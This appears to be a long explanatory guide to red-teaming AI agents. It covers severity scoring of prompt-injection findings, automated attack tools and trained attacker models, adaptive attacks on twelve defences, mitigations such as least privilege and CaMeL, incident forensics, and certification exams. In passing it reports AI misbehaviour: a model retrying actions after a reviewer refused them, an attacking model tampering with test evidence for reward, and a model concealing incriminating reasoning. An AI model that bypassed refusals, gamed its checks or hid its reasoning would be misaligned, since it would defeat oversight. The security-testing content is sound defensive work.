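### How severe is a flaw that works 14% of the time?

Companies often decide what to fix first by severity, usually using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which EchoLeak scored 9.3. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. For a version 4.0 base score, an assessor answers eleven multiple-choice questions, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. Five concern the attack, such as whether it works over the internet, requires a login or needs a victim to do something. The other six rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability,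 both in the flawed system and in systems beyond it. A published method turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

For the refund finding, the attacker works over the internet and needs no login, special conditions or help from a victim. An assessor might rate the harm to integrity as low, because each payment is limited to $200, and rate the other kinds of harm as none. These ratings give a base score of 6.9, the top of the medium band.

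The assessor would give the same answers whether the email worked in 2% of runs or 90%. The closest question is Attack Requirements, which Sysdig, a security company, lists among the additions in version 4.0. It covers flaws such as race conditions, where an attacker has to act within a brief window and may need several tries, but its only answers are "none" and "present". FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) cautions that the base score measures severity, not risk, and shouldn't be used alone. The company can add details about its own situation, but these don't include a success rate either.

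Agents also fit the scale poorly because the effect of a prompt injection depends on which tools the agent has at the time. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) points out that CVSS works because each familiar class of bug has a stable, measurable effect.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for this. It is still a draft, and the security vendor Spektion gives 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026. An assessor starts from the CVSS score and rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. For the support assistant, the ratings might be:

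| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It pays refunds without human approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can pay and send mail, within limits |
| Natural language | 1 | A plain email can set off a tool call |
| Use of context | 0.5 | It uses only emails, documents and customer records |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email leads to different outcomes |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show its actions but not the reasons |
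| Memory | 1 | It keeps notes between conversations |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses one company account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own instructions or code |

The ratings add up to 5.5 out of 10, and this share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 goes on top of the score. A multiplier of 0.97 applies when someone has demonstrated the attack but criminals aren't yet using it:

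6.9 + (10 − 6.9) × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 8.6

The finding moves from medium to high. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant towards inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP takes such a jump to mean that the company should restrict what the agent can do, because patching the underlying flaw alone would barely lower the risk.

AIVSS doesn't use the measured success rate either, and its rating for non-determinism can give a more reliable attack a lower score. If the assistant paid out on the malicious email every time, that rating would be 0 and the score would fall to 8.3, although the company would lose about seven times as much money. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one band as equal, so the lower score shouldn't change anyone's priorities, but it also wouldn't alert them to the larger loss.

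The formula also handles fixes crudely. Strong, tested protection multiplies the score by 0.67, the lowest multiplier allowed, which OWASP calls provisional. If an assessor changed only that multiplier after the company fixed its payment service, the refund finding would still score 5.7, even though the service now rejects every unearned refund. If the company's tracking system needs both scores, a tester can report them alongside the success rate, its interval and the likely loss.

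## How much of the testing can be automated?

Software can repeat known attacks, write new ones and score many of the results, but in the published studies people still chose what to attack and decided what counted as harm. Repetition is the easiest part to automate. Showing that the refund attack's success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 emails, which would be impractical to send by hand.

### Scanners, frameworks and searches

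A scanner sends known attacks to a system and checks the replies. *garak* (2024) describes an open-source scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that maps a network by sending data to machines and analysing what they return. Its "probes" send prompts to the target, and its "detectors" check the replies for signs of failure. It can test any system that holds a conversation, including the support assistant's chat window. A scan would quickly show whether well-known jailbreaks work there, but those attacks were not written to test how the assistant handles kettle refunds.

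Developers also train their models on published attacks, so a scanner's attacks go out of date. Before relying on a clean result, a tester should check who maintains the scanner now and when they last added attacks.

A framework gives testers the parts to build their own automated tests. The best documented framework is *PyRIT* (2024), the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which Microsoft's AI red team developed alongside its own work and had used in more than 100 operations. The tester connects it to a target, sets a goal, and chooses how to attack and how to score the replies. A test can run over several turns, with each message depending on the last reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation.

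Search methods try to improve an attack with every attempt, in a loop of four steps:

1. Propose an attack on a stated goal.
2. Try it on the target, in a place where a real attacker could put text.
3. Score how close the result came to the goal.
4. Revise the most promising attempts and repeat, until one succeeds or the budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in how they revise each attempt. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adapts gradient attacks from image classifiers to text. It adds a string of tokens to a request and uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that might make the model comply. Wallace and colleagues note that optimisers like this often need the model's weights and many queries, and that the strings they find may not work on other models.

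PAIR needs only the target's replies. A second language model reads them and keeps rewriting the prompt (*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Tree of Attacks (TAP) also uses a model to write prompts, but it develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones.

Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to its target. The model succeeded on more tasks when it could use each result to revise its next attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

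### Attackers that developers train

In these loops, only the prompt improves. Some developers now also train the attacking model, so that it starts each new task with skills from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a model, built to attack the company's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. According to ITPro, OpenAI then retrained the agent on the attacks that the attacking model found, giving priority to those that still worked.

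GPT-Red, which found the vending-machine attack, is a larger version of the same idea. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weakness.

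This training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent commercial models. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so the firm testing the support assistant can't use it. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) proposes a cheaper system, PIMiner, which aims to narrow the gap between search methods and trained attackers. Its targets included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both well behind the newest models.

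### Do scripts beat people?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a public site of hacking puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player has to get a language model to reveal a secret it was instructed to protect. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. The study counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of the rest.

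The researchers all worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and offers automated red-teaming software. They acknowledge several problems with the comparison, and the biggest is persistence. A person who quit after three prompts counts as a manual failure, and manual sessions averaged 8 attempts, compared with 472.5 for automated ones.

The labels make this worse because they mean the study partly compares people who kept going with people who gave up. The researchers automatically labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and it relied most on the number of requests.

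People also used automation disproportionately on hard puzzles, since few would write a script for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, and this probably lowered automation's overall success rate. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their cases, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Difficulty may explain this gap too, because many of the mixed cases may have begun with someone getting stuck. The researchers recommend combining the two approaches, but these figures are poor evidence for that advice.

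Comparing users on the same puzzle holds the difficulty constant. On one hard puzzle, about half of the 33 users automated their attacks, including all nine who solved it. On the most popular puzzle, the few who automated had a slightly lower success rate than the others (27% against 33%). Skill could explain some of the advantage on the hard puzzle, since people who can write an attack script may be better at the puzzles anyway.

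In one session, a script got a chatbot to reveal a protected database table on its 614th request, long after most people would have stopped. In another session, with a different puzzle, a person got the secret on the 12th attempt by turning the request into a riddle. Automation helps with long, repetitive searches, but the study can't show how much a given tester would gain from it.

### Does a trained model beat people?

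Automation did much better in OpenAI's newer comparison, which recreated the scenarios from Gray Swan's second competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. In the full paper, Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, so some of GPT-Red's lead must come from such testing.

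The human figure is hard to interpret because it is described as a share of scenarios in OpenAI's announcement but as an average success rate in the full paper. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI ran the test itself. A fairer comparison might narrow the gap considerably, but the results would probably have to change a great deal to put the humans ahead.

GPT-Red's training seems to matter most on difficult targets. In ten data-theft scenarios against OpenAI's programming agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss.

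### What do the tools miss?

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates testing tools. The researchers built 46 attack scenarios around ten real open-source agent applications and wrote programs that independently check whether each attack succeeded. So far they have published only two trials, both with Promptfoo, which isn't enough to rank the tools.

In one trial, Promptfoo posed as a programmer's colleague and failed to get a coding agent to reveal an access key within ten messages. A report would be wrong to call the agent secure because one attacker failed in so few messages. An attack that never reaches its target can also look like one that the target resisted, so testers have to record delivery failures separately.

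In the other trial, a private agent held a confidential memo about a merger, and Promptfoo could write only to a second agent in a group chat. The second agent refused at first. Promptfoo's fourth message claimed that a project lead had approved the request, and the agent accepted this without checking. After the fifth message, the second agent asked the private agent for the figures, without mentioning who wanted them or that it had doubted the requester's right to see them. It then posted the figures to the group.

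In this case, an automated tool chained weaknesses across two agents in five messages, although people often say such tools can't chain weaknesses across systems. Stronger evidence comes from the accidental breach in which one of Anthropic's models used stolen credentials to get further into a security company.

Business logic is a better example of what tools miss. A search tool given the goal of obtaining one refund that isn't owed can find an email that works, but it won't report that the payment code allows fifty such refunds to the same customer, or that a customer who bought a kettle at half price can reclaim the full price. Someone has to suspect these flaws and make them goals. A capable agent with access to the refund policy and the payment code might find them too, but the studies here didn't test that.

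Deciding whether an outcome matters is also difficult to automate. In the failed trial, the coding agent refused to reveal the key but told the stranger the key's length and the start of its hash, a value calculated from the key. Zhou and colleagues had defined success as disclosure of the key itself, so their checking program correctly recorded no violation. A tester might still report those hints, depending on how easy the key would be to guess.

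### Is human judgement irreplaceable?

Training companies often say in their publicity that automation should complement people's judgement. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a more careful case for this, based partly on the field's lack of a standard way to measure success.

Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on it, and some called the existing tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One interviewee's team did use ChatGPT to turn a few good examples of false information into many variants. The interviews predate GPT-Red, and most interviewees tested for harmful content, where meaning and context matter more than in a refund test.

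The claim that people are irreplaceable no longer looks true for writing attacks once somebody else has defined the goal, unless GPT-Red's results are badly wrong. It remains untested for choosing goals and weighing consequences. Zhou and colleagues decided in advance that the memo was secret and which three facts would count as a leak, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red a goal in every scenario, so these experiments can't show whether a model could have made those decisions.

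### What the tester does instead

Testers with these tools spend less time writing attack attempts and more time specifying them. OffSec, a training company, already expects candidates to use AI in its exam, and the industry body CREST has rules for testers who use AI. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions researchers gave to human and automated red teamers. People can work out a strategy from a description of the situation, while agents need attack methods spelled out in detail.

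For the refund test, the tester might specify a customer with one genuine order who can send up to 20 emails. The attack succeeds if the dummy payment server accepts a refund the order doesn't qualify for. The specification should also rule out changes to parts of the test that no real attacker could reach, such as the order record, because an attacking model rewarded for success may learn to make them. During GPT-Red's training, OpenAI used automatic checks to reject such attacks and gave them no reward.

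Checking the results takes more care than before, because a large search turns up lucky successes. Suppose the software sends 500 differently worded emails overnight, once each, and every one has a 1% chance of working:

500 × 0.01 = 5

The tester would find about five "working" attacks in the morning, none of them better than the other 495. Running each of the five another 50 times would show this, since an email with a 14% success rate should work about seven times, while one with a 1% rate probably wouldn't work at all.

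The tester also has to work out how many different weaknesses the successful attacks represent, since fifty rewordings of one trick count as one finding. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a high success rate shouldn't be a red team's only aim, and describes a method designed to find substantially different attacks. It adds that developers often judge variety by eye or use unpublished lists of strategies, so outsiders can't compare the range of attacks each method covers.

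Finally, the tester has to limit what the attacking agent can reach. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that people commonly tell such agents to disregard constraints, which is a good reason to enforce the scope in software. Zhou and colleagues give the attacker a short list of permitted operations. In one scenario, the attacker plays an outside seller who can post a product review but can't read customers' orders.

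To test the support assistant, the attacking agent would only need to put an email in the test mailbox and read the reply, so it needs no command line. A separate program, running under an account the agent can't use, should reset the system between runs and read the payment server's log. Otherwise the agent could change the evidence of whether its attack succeeded.

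## Which fixes can a tester recommend, and how well do they hold?

A tester can recommend making the model more resistant to attacks, putting filters around it, or limiting what the system can do. Limits hold best because they still work after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Resistant models and filters make attacks succeed less often, but the published success rates of these defenses depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

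### Changing the model or filtering its input

Instruction-ranking training, which teaches a model to prioritize instructions according to who gave them, made GPT-5-Mini considerably harder to attack. The kettle company can't retrain a hosted model this way, so its fix is to choose a resistant model and move to newer versions as they come out.

The company can itself mark untrusted text, using a method called spotlighting. The application's code puts special markers between trusted and untrusted text, and the system prompt explains what they mean. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences. The support assistant's code could wrap every customer email in such markers, though the model would still have to act on an honest refund request inside them.

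An injection classifier is a second, usually small, model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. The code blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers, such as "ignore my last email, the kettle works after all". The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like ordinary office advice.

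### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search tools with little compute. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. It used automated search, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, gradient methods, and a competition with more than 500 participants.

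| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The code repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | A specially optimised prompt discourages harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | 100% |
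| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A model has to repeat a secret word despite the incoming text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | A second run with a different task shows whether the tool calls change | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, the framework the US institute used to test agent hijacking. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same framework.

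MELON detects prompt injections by running the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the tool output probably caused it. An attacker who knew this could adapt by writing an injection that tells the model to ignore the injected instructions when summarising, so that the suspicious call appears only in the normal run.

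People did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every scenario. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red suggest that people may no longer have this advantage, but a defence still fails if either people or automated search can break it.

The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave its search access to the classifiers' confidence scores. A fraudster emailing the support address would have neither advantage, so the table shows that these defences can fail but not how often they would fail in real use. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, though they also bypassed several classifiers used together.

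A tester who recommends a filter should ask the vendor what the attackers in the filter's evaluation knew, whether they could change their attacks after a failure, and how many attempts they had. It is also worth spending a day attacking the filter with its documentation open.

### What developers report for the models of late 2026

The newest models resist injection much better than the ones Nasr's team attacked. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results for two of them. The Claude results are with reasoning switched on.

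| Model and test | Who ran the test | Attempts per scenario | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, 1,810 fixed attacks | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, automated attacks from GPT-Red | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) | Measured per attempt | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, 1,130 fixed attacks | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
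| Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, attacks from Gray Swan's Shade tool | Anthropic | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 of 40 with filters |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, attacks by professional testers | Anthropic | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios, or none with filters |

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

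The first and third rows use different sets of attacks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed 27.0% of the time on the set used for Astra and 20.0% on the set used for Opus 5. Both sets are also fixed, so they have the weakness that Nasr's team criticised, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the model. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 as a coding agent succeeded, yet 200 attempts were enough to break about a third of the scenarios. Shade had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so an attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might do better. At Astra's 0.21% success rate, an attacker would need about 330 emails for an even chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

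The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded against the whole product, but the model alone failed in 11 scenarios. Anthropic uses probes to inspect what the tools return and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. With these filters, successful attacks on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 29.7% of attempts to none. In the coding test, however, the probes alone barely helped Mythos 5. The attack success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11.

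Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2% (3 divided by 129). Each attacker also had only ten attempts.

Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks clearly better than Opus 4.6 did when operating a computer screen. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's newer test of the same kind, which also allowed 200 attempts per scenario, Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios. A tester can reasonably recommend upgrading an old model, but should rerun the company's own attacks afterwards, because none of these tests involved the company's refund tool.

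### Limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. The company could have ordinary code identify the customer from the email address and give the support assistant a temporary credential that opens only that customer's orders, instead of one account for all customers' records. If an injected email then led the model to try to fetch another person's address, the database would deny access.

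To keep data from leaving, the code can refuse to load outside images, remove links to unknown sites and restrict which addresses the agent's machine can contact. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch any address, so a tester has to check what an attacker could make each approved site do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injection can also put sensitive data in a plausible message, so the support assistant's code should choose the recipient itself, using the address on the customer's account.

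Developers also isolate agents that run commands. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from Anthropic that security teams can audit, along with a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. The sandbox limits the system itself, while the classifier is another filter that an attacker may be able to fool.

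### Asking a person first

Many agents ask their user to approve a payment or message before sending it. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask. OpenAI reports that in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

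These tests covered the model's own mistakes. The policy is also only text in the model's input, so a model that follows an attacker's instructions may never request approval. If the payment service blocks each payment until a member of staff approves it, the attacker can't remove that step by manipulating the model.

People who see the same question all day tend to stop reading it, which is called confirmation fatigue. Suppose the assistant handles 300 refunds a day and checking one properly takes two minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, and the reviewer will soon click "approve" without looking. If staff see only the refunds that fail an automatic check, perhaps 15 a day, the work takes half an hour.

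The approval screen should also show the order and the customer's refund history directly from the database, because an attacker may have influenced a summary the model wrote.

Another way to reduce the load is to have a second model approve actions. OpenAI's coding tool Codex does this for certain commands that would run outside its sandbox. OpenAI tested what agents did after the reviewing model rejected an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by requesting nearly the same action again, while Astra never did. So software has to enforce the refusal by blocking the action and close variants of it.

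### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A stricter approach is to lock in the agent's actions before it reads anything an outsider wrote. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL. Suppose a manager at the kettle company asks an assistant built this way to send the latest fault report to the supplier named in it.

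1. One model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the report, extract the supplier's address, send the report there.
2. A second model reads the report and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the report can't make it call one.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
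4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the company's policies. The address came from a document that outsiders can edit, so a sensible policy would stop the email or ask the manager.

Text in the report can't add a step to the program, such as sending out the customer list. This is CaMeL's main security guarantee, and it doesn't depend on either model spotting the attack. But the text can still make the second model return the attacker's address in place of the supplier's. Only the policy in step 4 prevents that, so the data is only as well protected as the policies somebody has written. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the report's claims are true, so if the report contains a false claim about a kettle, a summary of it will too.

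*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even restricted Python keeps features that make a program hard to check in advance, which weakens guarantees about where data will flow. It recommends CaMeL mainly to companies that can't retrain their models but need verifiable control over untrusted input.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. On AgentDojo, it completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Some tasks, such as "do whatever the email from accounts asks", don't suit a plan written in advance because the steps are in the untrusted text. A strict policy may also require the user to approve exceptions repeatedly, which brings back confirmation fatigue. Microsoft's FIDES similarly controls where information is allowed to flow.

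This problem is awkward for the support assistant because its requests come from strangers. The company could write a few fixed procedures for refunds, warranty questions and late deliveries. A model without tools would read each email, pick a procedure and extract the order number, and ordinary code would do the rest. An attacker could still get the model to pick the refund procedure, but any customer can do that. Requests that fit no procedure, such as one for half a refund and a replacement lid, would have to wait for a member of staff.

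### What remains at the support assistant

| Fix | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| More resistant model | Occasional successes, which an attacker can look for by sending more emails |
| Injection classifier | Attacks worded like normal customer mail, and honest emails blocked by mistake |
| Payment service checks the order | A customer lies about a fault in a kettle he really bought |
| Access only to the sender's records | Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox sees that customer's data |
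| Replies only to the address on the account, with no outside links or images | False promises or insults in the company's name |
| Staff approve unusual refunds | Hurried approvals, and fraud that looks usual |
| Fixed procedures | False facts inside a procedure, and slower service for unusual requests |

If the company can make only two changes, the order check and the restricted records are probably best. They protect the money and the customer data, and both are ordinary code that a tester can check directly. A classifier is quicker to install, but having one is not a good reason to leave the company account as it is. None of these fixes deals with a tampered package or model. The company needs signatures and an inventory for that.

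### Reconstructing an injected action

Some attacks will succeed anyway, and the company then has to find out what happened. Suppose the finance department notices a $180 refund that nobody can explain. The payment log shows only that the assistant requested it with a valid credential. To get from the payment back to the attacker's text, an investigator needs these records, joined by one identifier for each run:

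- The complete input to the model at every turn, with the source of each piece. Saving only the customer's message would miss a poisoned document or memory note.
- The exact version of each retrieved passage, since somebody may have edited or deleted the original.
- Every tool request, its contents, the credential used and the result, including requests that the software refused.
- Every change to memory, with the conversation that caused it.
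- Each approval, who gave it and what the screen showed them.
- The versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions and filters.

In this case, the input might contain a note exempting the customer from showing receipts. The memory log would show that the note came from an email three weeks earlier. To check whether the note caused the refund, the investigator can run the saved input many times on a test copy, with and without the note, and compare how often the model requests the refund payment.

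The assistant's own explanation of why it paid is much weaker evidence, because it will sound plausible whether or not it is true. The assistant's saved reasoning may help, but OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

The agent must not be able to alter the logs, or an injected instruction could make it erase the evidence. The logs will also contain customers' emails and order details, so they need access limits and a deletion date. That date can't be too early, since a poisoned note may have no effect for weeks. If another company runs the agent, some of the evidence will be on that company's machines, as in the ShadowLeak attack. A tester should therefore ask in advance which records the supplier keeps and how quickly it would hand them over.

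In an incident, the company should first switch off the refund tool while leaving the assistant able to answer questions, which is possible only if the tool has its own switch. Staff then save the logs, replace any credentials the agent could reach and confirm that the old ones no longer work. That last check would have caught the Cline developers' mistake. Next, staff search other emails, documents and memory notes for the same text and remove every copy, including those in the retrieval store.

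A tester can rehearse this by planting a harmless note in a test copy and asking the company's staff to trace the resulting refund back to its source. If they can't find the note, the logs need fixing before the assistant gets another tool.

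## How is this work taught and examined?

Training companies teach this work through lessons and practice labs, where students attack AI applications set up for the purpose. The exams vary more than the courses do. EC-Council's exam lasts six hours and is mostly multiple choice, while Hack The Box gives candidates a week to attack a simulated company and write a report. Most of these exams were new in 2026, so their prices and rules may well change.

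### COASP

EC-Council launched the COASP course in March 2026. Its brochure, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, lists ten modules. The course begins with testing methods, gathering public information about a target, and fuzzing, which means feeding software many odd inputs to see what breaks. Five modules then cover prompt injection, adversarial machine learning, poisoned training data, agents, and the supply chain. The course ends with hardening a system and investigating an incident.

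Students get 30 labs. EC-Council's list of techniques includes flipping labels in training data, altering sound recordings to fool a transcription model, and attacking a search box that turns questions into database commands. The brochure names 27 tools. Some are for testing AI, such as garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, while others are ordinary security tools, such as Burp Suite for web testing and TruffleHog for finding passwords left in code. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are odder choices, because they measure whether a model treats groups of people unequally.

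EC-Council aligns the course with MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, three OWASP lists and the US Defense Department's description of an AI test specialist's work. In late November 2026, EC-Council still cited the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list instead of the August 2026 edition, but this makes little difference to what students learn.

The amount of teaching in the course is less clear. The course page, also titled *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, lists durations for ten modules that total 545 minutes, or about nine hours, while the brochure lists the course as five days. EC-Council doesn't explain the difference, but the minutes probably cover only the recorded lessons. Five eight-hour days would leave about 31 hours for the labs, questions and breaks, or roughly an hour per lab.

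If so, the lessons move quickly. Evasion, membership inference and model extraction get 45 minutes in total, while prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaked prompts and unsafe output handling share 50. A student who wants to understand these attacks well enough to adapt them will need the labs and a lot of reading.

The six-hour exam has 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical tasks, and a supervisor watches candidates live. At two minutes per multiple-choice question, a candidate would have about 46 minutes for each task, so the practical work could take up most of the exam, but it may count for much less of the score. If all 70 items carried equal weight, the tasks would make up about 7% of the marks. An employer who cares about practical skill should ask EC-Council how it weights the tasks.

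EC-Council's documents also give different pass marks and experience requirements. According to the brochure, the pass mark is 70–80% and candidates need three years in cybersecurity. According to the page for exam applicants, *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, the pass mark is 60–85% and candidates need either two years in information security or attendance at an official course. The pass mark is a range because EC-Council uses several versions of the exam and sets each version's mark by the difficulty of its questions. In April 2026, the company was still inviting people to apply for a beta exam.

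By November, prices started at $1,699 for the self-paced course, $2,499 for live online teaching and $3,299 for classroom teaching. Students can use the labs for six months and the other materials for a year. To keep the certificate, they must earn 120 continuing-education credits every three years.

### OSAI

OffSec, which also runs the OSCP exam in conventional penetration testing, released its AI-300 course on 31 March 2026. It offered the first dates for the exam, the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI), from 15 July.

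The 11 modules in OffSec's syllabus focus on the applications companies build. Students attack agents, retrieval stores, embeddings, MCP servers and groups of agents that exchange messages, then move on to the supply chain and the machines that run models. The syllabus has no separate module on fooling classifiers. OffSec's *AI-300* lists an estimated 50 to 100 hours of content and a starting price of $1,749.

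In the remotely supervised exam, candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company. OffSec's exam guide describes ten machines. Six of them form two chains of three, each starting from a machine that candidates can reach from outside. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the computer that manages logins for the whole network. Another machine with an AI weakness is separate from the chains, and candidates can reach it only after getting into the internal network. The remaining two have no planted weaknesses and are there for realism.

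OffSec doesn't say how many machines in the chains have AI weaknesses, but its scoring rules settle the number. An AI machine in a chain is worth 15 points and a traditional one 10. The standalone AI machine is worth 15 and the domain controller 5, so 80 of the 100 points are left for the six machines in the chains. If *a* of those six are AI machines, then

15a + 10(6 − a) = 80, so a = 4.

| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
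|---|---|---|---|
| AI machines in the chains | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Traditional machines in the chains | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Standalone AI machine | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Domain controller | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| All scored targets | 8 | | 100 |

The five AI targets carry 75 points, which is exactly the pass mark. A candidate can miss one of them and still pass, but missing two would lose 30 points and leave at most 70. Completing only one chain is also not enough, because its three machines, the standalone machine and the domain controller would total only 65 points even if all three chain machines were AI machines.

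A candidate who knows only AI attacks would struggle. A traditional machine may be between the entry point and the next AI target, and getting past it could take a stolen password or an ordinary software flaw. Candidates also have to move between machines inside the network, a standard skill in penetration testing but not in machine learning.

When the attack ends, candidates have another 24 hours to submit a report. OffSec wants every step, command and screenshot, in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the attack by copying and pasting. It deducts points for gaps and doesn't let candidates add anything later. Someone who exploits only the five AI targets fails if the report loses even one point.

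Reproducing an attack by copying and pasting is an awkward standard for language models, because the same text may work once and fail the next time. Under the guide, candidates earn points for a correct answer and a complete write-up, but not for measuring the success rate. A prompt injection that works in 2% of runs could score as high as one that works in 90%, although a client would want to know how often it works.

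Candidates may use any notes, websites and tools, but can't get help from other people. OffSec expects them to use AI at every stage, and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely difficult. OffSec's press release, *Introducing OSAI* (2026), stresses human judgement. In the exam, much of that judgement goes into directing AI tools and working out why an attempt failed.

People who pass receive two credentials. According to OffSec's course FAQ, the OSAI never expires, while the OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training or another approved activity.

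### COAE

Hack The Box launched its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) on 2 April 2026. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a seven-day practical exam in which candidates assess the AI systems of a simulated company. They prepare with a 12-module course that Hack The Box developed with Google. Individuals get both the course and the exam through an annual subscription.

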